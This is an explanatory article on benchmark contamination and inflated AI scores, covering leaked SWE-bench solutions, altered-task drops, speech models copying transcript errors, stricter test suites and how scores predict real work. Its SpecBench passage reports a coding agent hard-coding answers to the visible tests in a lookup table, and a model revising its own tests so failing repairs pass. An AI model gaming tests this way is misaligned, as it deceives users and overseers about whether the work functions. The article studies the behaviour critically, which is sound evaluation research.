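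Running a benchmark again doesn't reveal whether its questions and answers leaked into training. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 says in *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and that Artificial Analysis measured 67% in its own run. The independent run is good evidence that Moonshot reported its result honestly, but it used the same tasks, so anything the model remembered from training would have helped it equally in both runs.

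Nobody has measured how many points the recall added. If K3.1 Pro solved all nine tasks in the GAIR check only because it knew the hidden rules, its score on those 63 tasks would be about 14 points too high. The figure could be much smaller, since the model might have solved some of the nine anyway and may have failed others. It could also be larger if the model used rules it never mentioned in its reasoning.

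### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because solutions had leaked, which raises scores. It also found that some tests rejected correct work, which lowers scores.

OpenAI checked for leaked solutions by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had access to each task's human-written fix and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced details of the bug report and the exact code change. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition that a third fix had added.

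GPT-5 could have given the answers away in its questions, so OpenAI used another AI judge to check for this in the strongest cases, and its staff reviewed the published examples by hand. These examples show that all three models had seen some of the solutions. But OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks affected, so its audit doesn't show how many points leakage added to any model's score.

In its audit of the tests, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one test for the code-checking tool Pylint loads a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. In another 26,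 the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. One SymPy task describes a single fault, but its tests cover three. The remaining seven had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. A model that had never seen the benchmark would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, however good it was at programming. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests could account for most of the remaining failures.

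Faulty tests alone would hold back every model roughly equally, but when solutions have also leaked into training, the tests favor models that have memorized more of them. A model that has memorized the original Pylint repair can also reproduce the function name that the test requires, so it can pass where a good programmer who hadn't seen the repair would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On such tasks, a higher score is more likely to come from memorization than from programming skill.

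Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which covers the organisation's own runs on 484 of the tasks, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after using the same questioning method and finding fewer and milder cases of leakage, with no model reproducing a complete repair. But in a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

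## What happens when familiar tests are changed

Outsiders seldom see a model's training data, but they can give the model an unfamiliar test. They can write new questions of the same kind, alter the tasks in an existing benchmark, or keep the tasks and grade the answers more strictly. If the score falls, part of the old score may have come from preparation for the original test, but other reasons for the drop are hard to rule out.

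An early example is GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI commissioned it because they suspected that models had partly memorised GSM8K. To keep the difficulty equal, they compared the two sets on features such as the number of steps in a solution and the share of problems that people could solve. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and that in several model families nearly every size did worse. But the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting, and even models with large drops could solve many problems they had never seen.

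### Small changes to coding tasks

In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which alters 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch. Lo and Lo changed each task's requirements or starting code, and updated the tests and reference solution to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that small changes, such as requiring lowercase file names, sharply lowered many models' scores.

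The GAIR researchers repeated the comparison with two models, using the same harness for both versions of the tasks. These are the pass@1 scores:

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 |
| Kimi's lead | 8.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

Kimi stayed ahead, so a buyer choosing between the two would make the same choice from either test. Its lead shrank by 2.5 points, but this may be luck. The researchers made four attempts at each original task and only two at each altered one. If every attempt is independent, the change has a standard error of about 6 points. The drops in score are three to four times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be luck.

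The paper suggests that leading models may overfit to specific benchmarks. The drops are consistent with that, but they don't establish it.

### What a drop can mean

The altered tasks may simply be harder. An extra requirement gives a model one more thing to get wrong, and a change to the starting code can make a fault harder to find. If so, even a model with no preparation for DeepSWE would lose points, as the ImageNet models did on Recht and colleagues' slightly harder photographs.

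One check is to subtract the drop of a reference model that finished training before the original benchmark came out:

excess drop = suspected model's drop − reference model's drop

Kimi lost 15.8 points on MaxxBench, but the GAIR researchers tested no reference model, so we can't tell from their figures how much of that drop was excess. The excess would be the full 15.8 points if a reference model lost nothing, but only 3.8 if it lost 12.

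Even an excess drop can mislead, because harder tasks don't affect all models equally. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for six models on two versions of a coding benchmark. The company, which makes the coding agent Devin, deliberately made the newer version harder, with higher grading standards and reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop |
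|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

SWE-2 fell from third place to last, and its score dropped 17 points more than Opus 5.5's. Its developer may have tuned it to tasks like those in version 1.1, but SWE-2 may also be worse at large tasks, which count for more in version 2.0. A reference model is therefore most useful when the two versions are about equally hard.

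Benchmark makers could write two versions of every task and choose at random which one to publish, so that the published and unpublished versions would be equally hard on average. If a model later did much better on the published ones, the likely cause would be exposure to them. This comparison still wouldn't detect practice that helps equally with both versions.

Wrong answers can also show why a score fell. If a model keeps using the original file names after the task asks for lowercase ones, it is probably following the old task from memory. Faulty code with the right file names doesn't suggest this. Hume AI's study of speech recognition looks for errors that suggest memorization.

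### Speech models that copy mistakes

Lebryk and colleagues tested 11 openly available speech recognition models, mainly on VoxPopuli, the benchmark made from European Parliament recordings. Speech benchmarks usually measure the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted + missing + added words) / words in the official transcript

A lower rate is better, so a model improves its score by repeating a mistake in the official transcript, such as writing "in a position" where the speaker says "in a role".

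To find such mistakes, the researchers had four of the models transcribe every recording, then looked for places where all four agreed but differed from the official transcript. When they scored one of the four, they used only the other three. They found 1,113 apparent mistakes in 745 recordings, affecting about 3% of all the words. People had corrected a subset of the transcripts by hand, and their corrections included 93% of the mistakes the models had found there.

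The six models with the lowest word error rates, from 5.4% to 5.8%, also copied the most mistakes, reproducing between 18% and 30% of them. The other five had word error rates of 6.5% or more, and none copied more than 10%.

Copying the mistakes directly improves a model's score. Cohere-Transcribe copied 30% of them, while OpenAI's Whisper copied 2%. Because about 3% of the words contain mistakes, that difference lowers Cohere-Transcribe's word error rate by roughly 0.8 points relative to Whisper's. The worst of the six leaders was only 0.7 points ahead of the best of the other five models, so copying may explain much of the leaders' advantage.

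The researchers also silenced spoken numbers in the recordings and checked whether the models wrote them anyway. Nothing in a speaker's tone should reveal that a silenced number was 50. Yet the top models recovered about 40% of the silenced numbers in LibriSpeech, a benchmark made from audiobooks. A model can guess some numbers from the rest of the sentence, so the researchers measured how much the recording added to the guess:

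audio lift = [log P(number, given the recording) − log P(number, given silence)] / characters in the number

In the first term, the model gets the audio without the number, and in the second it gets no audio, but both include the surrounding words as text. For Cohere-Transcribe on VoxPopuli, the average lift was 1.52. At that rate, the surrounding audio makes the correct two-digit number about 21 times as likely. When a generic artificial voice read the same sentences, the lift fell to 0.54, or about 3 times as likely. For Whisper, it rose from 0.70 to 1.01, so artificial speech doesn't always lower the lift.

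This evidence is weaker than the evidence from copied mistakes. The researchers compared the real recordings with artificial ones of the same sentences, made with cloned voices of new parliamentary speakers. Only two models, Cohere-Transcribe and Canary-Qwen, recovered significantly more numbers from the real recordings.

The remaining test covered words with two accepted spellings. VoxPopuli's transcripts always use "Mr", while LibriSpeech's use "Mister". The researchers measured how often each model matched each benchmark's spelling and took the lower of the two rates. A model that always uses one spelling scores zero, and one that picks at random would score at most 50% on average. Six of the 11 models scored significantly above 50%, so they were adjusting their spelling to the benchmark.

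Eight models also scored above 50% on pairs such as "any one" and "anyone", even though LibriSpeech uses both forms. They must have relied on differences between recordings within the benchmark. Old-fashioned prose may itself suggest the older spelling, and matching a house style does little harm, but the points gained this way don't measure how well a model recognizes speech.

### What switches the copying on

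A model might make the same mistake as a human transcriber simply because the speaker mumbled. To test this, the researchers cut the recordings down to a second or so around each mistake. Cohere-Transcribe then copied 13% of the mistakes, down from 30% with the full recordings, and the other five leading models also copied far fewer. The models could often transcribe the right words from the short clips but wrote the wrong ones when given the whole recording.

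The clearest example is the "thank you, Mr President" that VoxPopuli's transcripts leave out at the start of speeches. In one set of recordings, Cohere-Transcribe never wrote these words when given the full recording, but wrote them 94% of the time when given only the opening. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal also never wrote them in English, but included them 61% of the time when the researchers asked for a Spanish translation.

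Copying also depended on the speaker's voice. When a generic artificial voice read the sentences, Cohere-Transcribe copied under 2% of the mistakes. Artificial copies of VoxPopuli speakers' voices triggered copying much as the real recordings did, so the clarity of artificial speech doesn't fully explain the drop.

The researchers then changed the context without touching the speech itself, by adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of each VoxPopuli recording. They also collected new European Parliament recordings from June 2026, after all the models had finished training. The official transcripts of these recordings contain the same kinds of mistake. The table gives the share of mistakes each model copied:

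| Model | VoxPopuli | VoxPopuli plus conversation | New recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere-Transcribe | 30% | 6% | 12% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 5% | 15% |
| Granite-Speech | 21% | 20% | 12% |
| Higgs-Audio | 21% | 3% | 17% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 19% | 5% | 19% |
| Parakeet | 18% | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9% | 4% | 9% |
| Moonshine | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 4% | 3% | 13% |
| Kimi-Audio | 3% | 4% | 14% |
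| Whisper | 2% | 2% | 7% |

Adding a few seconds of unrelated talk nearly stopped the copying in five of the six leading models. Added audio could also increase it. When artificial copies of the new speakers' voices read the VoxPopuli sentences, adding a real VoxPopuli clip increased the share of mistakes the same five models copied by 4 to 10 points, compared with adding other speech. The sixth model, Granite-Speech, barely reacted to added audio in either case.

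On VoxPopuli, the six leading models copied an average of 22% of the mistakes and the other five about 5%. On the new recordings, the averages were roughly 15% and 11%. Most of the difference between the groups therefore disappeared, as one would expect if the leading models' copying were tied to the benchmark. But Phi-4-Multimodal copied as much as before, and several models that had rarely copied on VoxPopuli did so more often on the new recordings, so the results don't support the claim that every model copies only when it recognises the benchmark.

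Models could also copy mistakes without memorising the transcripts, by learning the transcribers' habits from VoxPopuli's public training set. In the version on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 40% of the speakers in the test also appear in the training set, but the leading models copied no more mistakes for those speakers than for the others (22% against 26%). The models that copied the most had mostly trained on less than a million hours of speech, compared with 40 million for Qwen3-ASR. The transcribers' habits may be more prominent in a smaller training set, though the researchers didn't train any models to test this.

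Researchers sometimes create a new speech benchmark by adding noise or echo to an old one, but this doesn't always remove the inflation in scores. With background noise, Canary-Qwen copied 3% of the mistakes instead of 22%, but Cohere-Transcribe still copied 29%. Cohere-Transcribe would therefore keep much of its unearned advantage on a noisy version of VoxPopuli.

### A better score without better hearing

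Lebryk and colleagues also reduced the copying by changing the models' internal activity. They recorded a model's activity while it processed the same speech followed by either a VoxPopuli clip or other audio, and calculated the average difference. They then removed this component from its activity while it transcribed real benchmark recordings. Copying fell by 82% to 92% in Cohere-Transcribe, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet.

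The change made the models' transcripts more accurate but worsened their benchmark scores. Their word error rates rose when measured against the official transcripts and fell by 25% to 40% when measured against the corrected ones.

A speech model can therefore have an inflated score without being better or worse in ordinary use. If it leaves out "thank you" only when a recording resembles VoxPopuli, a doctor dictating notes won't be affected. The doctor also gets no benefit from the higher score, and may have passed over a model that transcribes just as well because of it. People who transcribe parliamentary debates are affected, because some of the copying carried over to new recordings.

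The researchers studied finished models, so they couldn't check whether learning these habits had used up training that would have improved the models elsewhere. This could have happened even if nobody can tell from the output.

### Stricter tests for the same code

In programming benchmarks, a wrong repair counts as correct if it passes the tests. One SWE-bench Verified task requires the program to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 repairs that left out the conversion still passed.

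In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the benchmark's tasks but made the tests stricter. They first had a language model write tests for relevant code that the original tests never ran. They then generated plausible but wrong repairs that could pass the existing tests, and added tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks.

Researchers applied new tests to 11,041 repairs that the original tests had accepted, taken from the top 30 entries on the leaderboard. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, about a fifth. The top five entries lost an average of 14.56 points, and the leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

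All 30 entries changed rank, which sounds as if the leaderboard had been meaningless. But the old and new rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.82, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This can be turned into a typical change in rank:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank changes) / (n³ − n)

With 30 entries, 0.82 corresponds to a typical shift of about five places. The ranking could still separate strong entries from weak ones, but it did not reliably identify the best of the top few.

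Drops of this kind show that the original scores were inflated, because the benchmark gave credit for code that didn't work. They don't necessarily show benchmaxxing, since a model that was never trained to do well on SWE-bench can also write an incomplete repair that passes because the tests don't cover the missing part. Leakage isn't needed to explain the drops either. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI had found less leakage, the average drop was slightly larger, at 16.46 points.

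The stricter tests may also have rejected some correct repairs by demanding unnecessary details, as did some of the original tests that OpenAI criticised. Yu and colleagues included a step to stop the new tests from depending on how the original programmer had written the fix. They also classified 100 of the rejected repairs, attributing 75 to wrong logic or incomplete fixes and 25 to failures on data types or unusual inputs. Their categories don't include correct repairs rejected by mistake, so the sample doesn't show how often that happened.

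### Passing the tests a model can see

Weak tests do more damage when a model has access to them while it works, because it can keep changing its code until they pass. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied this at IBM with two older models. Each model wrote both a repair and a test for it, and the researchers then ran the benchmark's hidden tests. Among repairs that passed the model's own test, 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed the hidden tests.

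Claude was then allowed to revise the repairs that had failed its own tests, or the tests themselves. After this, 22 more repairs passed Claude's tests. Eight of them also passed the hidden tests, but the other 14 failed, so most of the apparent gain was false.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, examined the same problem in much larger programs. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating system. The agents received a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering a single feature. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables and group the results, while a hidden test asks for both at once. The researchers measured

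gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, so only the hidden tests could separate good programs from bad ones. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, scored about 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. Stronger models generally had smaller gaps, but all of them had one.

Large gaps were also more common with longer programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some short tasks also had large gaps.

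In the most extreme case, the task was to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line table. Its program just looked up each answer, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run discarded it because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by benchmark score could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

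Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent exploits the score instead of doing what the user wants. The lookup table fits that description, but such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not in combination. The specification required the combinations to work, but they are harder to program than single features, so an agent could fail the hidden tests while honestly trying to meet the specification.

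One of their experiments helps separate the two explanations. The researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the hidden tests unchanged. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been capable of much of the missing work but had lacked feedback showing that it was needed. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. In those cases the agents may not have been good enough at programming.

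## Whether higher scores mean more useful work

Hidden tests can catch a program that doesn't work, but they can't show whether anyone would want to use it. A score's predictive validity is how well it predicts results on the work people care about. This is separate from whether the score is inflated. A typing test can measure typing speed exactly and still be useless for choosing a translator. Inflated scores can also be useful. If preparation adds ten points to every model's score, for example, the ranking stays the same.

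Researchers measure predictive validity by comparing benchmark scores with an outside result, called a criterion. Suppose three coding models score 60%, 70% and 80% on a benchmark, and programmers accept 20%, 30% and 40% of their work. The scores rank the models correctly but overstate each one's acceptance rate by 40 percentage points. A buyer could rely on these scores to choose between the models, but they would mislead a manager deciding how many programmers to hire.

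### Working code that maintainers reject

In open-source projects, maintainers decide whether to merge a programmer's proposed change into the official code. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the standard for merging with automatic tests in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave 18 real tasks from two large projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed all the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the model's changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge.

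All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish them, about a third of the 1.3 hours the tasks typically took a human programmer. These are rough estimates from very few cases, but they suggest that code that fails review can still save time.

In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change.

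Reviewers don't always agree on what is good enough, so METR also showed the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore adjusted each model's result:

adjusted acceptance = share of the model's changes accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted acceptance rate is 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points below the models' SWE-bench score, and the unadjusted rate was 35 points below it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after the adjustment.

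Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the reported fault or broke other code. The tests were too weak to catch these failures, which inflated the score. Other changes worked and were correctly scored as fixes, but the maintainers rejected them because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The tests don't measure those qualities.

Newer models had their code accepted more often than older ones, so at least part of their progress on the benchmark was progress in writing acceptable code. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers the evidence for this difference weak. Among models that led the field at their release, the difference was 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

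The study may understate what the models could do, because each had one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, whereas a human programmer normally could. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. But it told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

A maintainer's decision is an imperfect criterion too, because it can depend on who wrote the code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of code reviewers, 85.4% of respondents said they would accept a person's documentation update without further explanation if it had passed automatic checks, but only 66.9% said the same of an AI model's. METR avoided this problem by hiding who had written the code.

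Reviewers can also be too lenient. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined AI-written performance fixes that software projects had merged. In most cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence that the fix had worked.

### Grading code by a maintainer's standards

Cognition's FrontierCode builds maintainers' requirements into the benchmark, so nobody has to review each answer by hand. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They made the instructions about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's, leaving the model to infer the rest from the project, as a human contributor would.

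Maintainers mark some requirements as blocking, meaning that they would refuse to merge a change that failed any of them. The score for each solution is then

0, if it fails a blocking requirement; otherwise, the weighted share of all requirements it meets.

Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Other checks limit which files the model may change, and an AI judge assesses qualities such as readability. The model's own tests must fail on the old code, a requirement that would have exposed the uninformative tests in *Merged, Not Measured*. Another AI tool adapts the benchmark's tests to the model's function names, so that a correct solution doesn't fail just because its names differ from those the tests expect.

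In one task, the model has to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly. Users would see the same text, but if a programmer later redirected the function's output, only the first line of these warnings would go to the new destination. The maintainer had made it a blocking requirement to use the function throughout, so the solution scored zero.

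In June 2026 Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These figures imply a score of about 87% on the easiest 50, if the model did best at the same effort setting on all three sets. The headline score therefore depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark's makers keep. Because the 13.4% comes from only the hardest tasks, it can't be read as the share of the model's everyday work that programmers would accept.

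Version 2.0, from October 2026, has 43% more blocking requirements. According to Cognition, many of the new requirements test thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program, the model should also fix the same bug if it exists in a similar part. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a score of 45.5%. Because a solution can't earn more than full marks, at least that share of its attempts met every blocking requirement.

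DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 19.3% on FrontierCode, although the GAIR researchers had measured 75.8% for it on DeepSWE, where passing the tests is enough. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their grading, so the gap can't be attributed to code quality alone. FrontierCode is probably a better guide than tests alone to what maintainers accept. But its requirements only predict whether maintainers would merge the code, and outsiders can't check the tasks because Cognition, which sells a coding agent, keeps them private.

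### Tests built from paid work

For other kinds of work, benchmark makers have built tests from jobs that people were paid to do. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and nearly $600 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

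When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best rate was 2.5%, or about six projects. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the rise may come from a better harness. The testers added a second AI agent that criticises each piece of work until it approves the work or the budget runs out, and they allowed Fable 5 $150 per project. This is a fair way to measure what a customer could get, but it makes the models' own improvement harder to judge.

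The testers also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which they had adjusted to match people's verdicts on earlier models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. Its ranking of the models still agreed closely with the human one, with a correlation of 0.90. An AI judge of this kind could help a buyer compare models, but it would greatly overstate how much work they can do.

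One project shows how a judge can overrate a model's work. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model of the room, which was crude and unfinished. To notice this, a judge has to open the design file in the right software and inspect it, which AI agents still do poorly.

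AI models do much better on OpenAI's GDPval, which compares their answers with those of professionals who have an average of 14 years' experience, on tasks from 44 occupations. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that when GDPval came out in 2025, evaluators preferred the best model's answer in 47% of cases. GPT-5.2 later matched the professionals, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* The same model's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%.

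This contrast probably comes mainly from differences in the tasks. GDPval's instructions are detailed and its tasks need little outside context, while freelance clients often leave a lot unstated. The Remote Labor Index also includes more work in design and video software. Both scores could be accurate, but GDPval is more relevant to a firm that wants well-specified reports written.

Epoch AI also criticizes GDPval because models matched professionals on it while AI's effects on the economy stayed small. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because firms take time to adopt even good tools. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful as scores on both benchmarks rise. They add that even very high scores wouldn't show that AI can do a whole job, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

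More recent GDPval results rank models against one another, so ratings can keep rising without showing how the work compares with a professional's. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, for example, reports a rating of 1861 for Claude Opus 5 on GDPval-AA v2, Artificial Analysis' version of the benchmark, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5.

### Scores that predict only some tasks

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) directly tested whether scores on common-sense benchmarks predict performance on related tasks. They ran 23 open models from six families on four such benchmarks, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and on eight other tasks that depend on similar background knowledge, such as understanding that a person in a story holds a false belief.

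A model that is good at most things will do well on both the commonsense benchmarks and the tasks, so a simple correlation wouldn't show that the benchmarks measure common sense in particular. Gevers and Daelemans first predicted each model's task results from its size and its scores on three unrelated tests. They then checked whether adding the commonsense scores improved the predictions for a family of models they had left out of the calculation. The improvement was strong and consistent for only two of the eight tasks, the one on false beliefs and the one on whether stories are physically possible. Predictions for the sarcasm task, for example, remained poor.

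The researchers repeated the comparison with corrected versions of the four benchmarks, two that leave out flawed questions and two that reword the originals. The corrected versions mostly ranked the models in the same order and didn't predict the other tasks any better. Fixing a benchmark's errors makes its scores more accurate, but that doesn't help predict useful work if the questions have little to do with it.

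The eight tasks are themselves short tests rather than real use. The smallest has 31 questions, so a score on it can have a standard error of about 9 points, which could hide a real relationship. None of the models had more than 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's leading models.

An image generator with a higher benchmark score is sometimes the worse product. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that one configuration of the open model Boogu-Image scored 0.92 on GenEval, an automated test of whether images match their descriptions. The developers instead released a configuration that scored 0.85, because they considered it stronger.

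This is a developer's judgement of its own work, and a team with a lower score has a reason to discount the test. The team's comparison of six recent image models is better evidence. GPT-Image-2 ranked first in LMArena's public votes but in the middle on GenEval and a similar benchmark. The team attributes the gap to unrealistic prompts, saturation and leaked test data. Leakage would be a form of inflation, and the comparison doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Votes are also an imperfect guide to usefulness, since voters may prefer an attractive picture that doesn't suit a paying client.

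### More code but fewer extra releases

The most direct criterion is how much more people achieve with AI than without it. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, define utility as

what a person can do after using the system − what they could do before

and describe 28 cases in which systems that had done well on standard measures disappointed in use. In one, a hospital warning system missed 67% of sepsis cases despite good results in its developer's own checks. Because Mondal and Bhardwaj collected failures, their cases show that the problem occurs in several fields but not how common it is.

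In a METR experiment from early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. Leading models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks at the time. Both the models and the ways people use them have changed greatly since then.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, September 2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. Writing code is only part of producing software. People also have to decide what to build, review the changes, test the product and persuade customers to use it, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that most of the extra code was worthless.

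A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. If coding takes up a share *f* of the work on a release and AI makes it *s* times as fast, then

releases, compared with before = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

A rise of 180% means 2.8 times as much activity. If coding used to be 36% of the work and became 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by 30%, even if the AI's code were as good as the old code. If AI wrote the code instantly, releases would rise by only 56%. The 36% is an assumption chosen to match the result, and coding activity isn't the same as speed. But the calculation shows why the study measures adoption and bottlenecks as well as models. A company with slow reviews would gain little from a better model, even if the benchmark were valid.

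*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence that the extra code was sound. But the number of pull requests had become a target, and a developer can raise it by splitting one change into two.

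### Why scores rise together

A model's score on one benchmark is closely linked to its scores on others, which we wouldn't expect if benchmarks mostly rewarded unrelated tricks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They had scores for only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs and tried to predict missing scores from the others.

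Their method gives each model two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and each benchmark two weights, b₁ and b₂. In simplified form,

log(score / (1 − score)) ≈ a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

The left side stretches the scale so that predictions stay between 0% and 100%. Suppose a model's numbers are 2 and 1. On a benchmark with weights of 0.5 and 0.4, the right side is 1.4, which corresponds to a score of 80%. If the weights are 0.5 and −0.4, the right side is 0.6, which corresponds to a score of about 65%. A computer finds the numbers and weights that best fit the known scores, then uses them to predict the missing scores.

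Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors explained over 90% of the variation among models tested on the same benchmarks. When they hid scores they already had and predicted them, the typical error was 4.6 points. With results from five well-chosen benchmarks, it fell to 3.9 points. That is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a mediocre one, but not to rank the leading models, whose scores often differ by less.

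This pattern is evidence against the view that each high score is a separate product of benchmaxxing. A result that a company had inflated by 20 points would stand out from the model's other results. But inflation that affected all benchmarks equally wouldn't stand out, and about half of the scores came from the models' own developers.

Epoch AI found a similar result across 39 benchmarks. A single "General Capability" component accounted for about half of the variation in scores. The next component was much smaller, and Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because it seemed to reflect how much a model resembled Anthropic's Claude. Models that scored high on it were good at using computers and completing long tasks, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. This suggests that a company's priorities affect how well its model does on particular benchmarks, but less than the model's general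 capability does.

A strong common component has at least two possible explanations. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, improving one underlying ability makes a model better at nearly everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but companies work on all of them because customers want them. Scores would rise together in either world. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents hadn't also made its models exceptional at mathematics.

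The contingent explanation is compatible with benchmaxxing. If the priority tests that Lambert describes are roughly the same at every company, a company with more money and data could lead on all of them. Researchers would then find a common factor that partly measures preparation for those tests.

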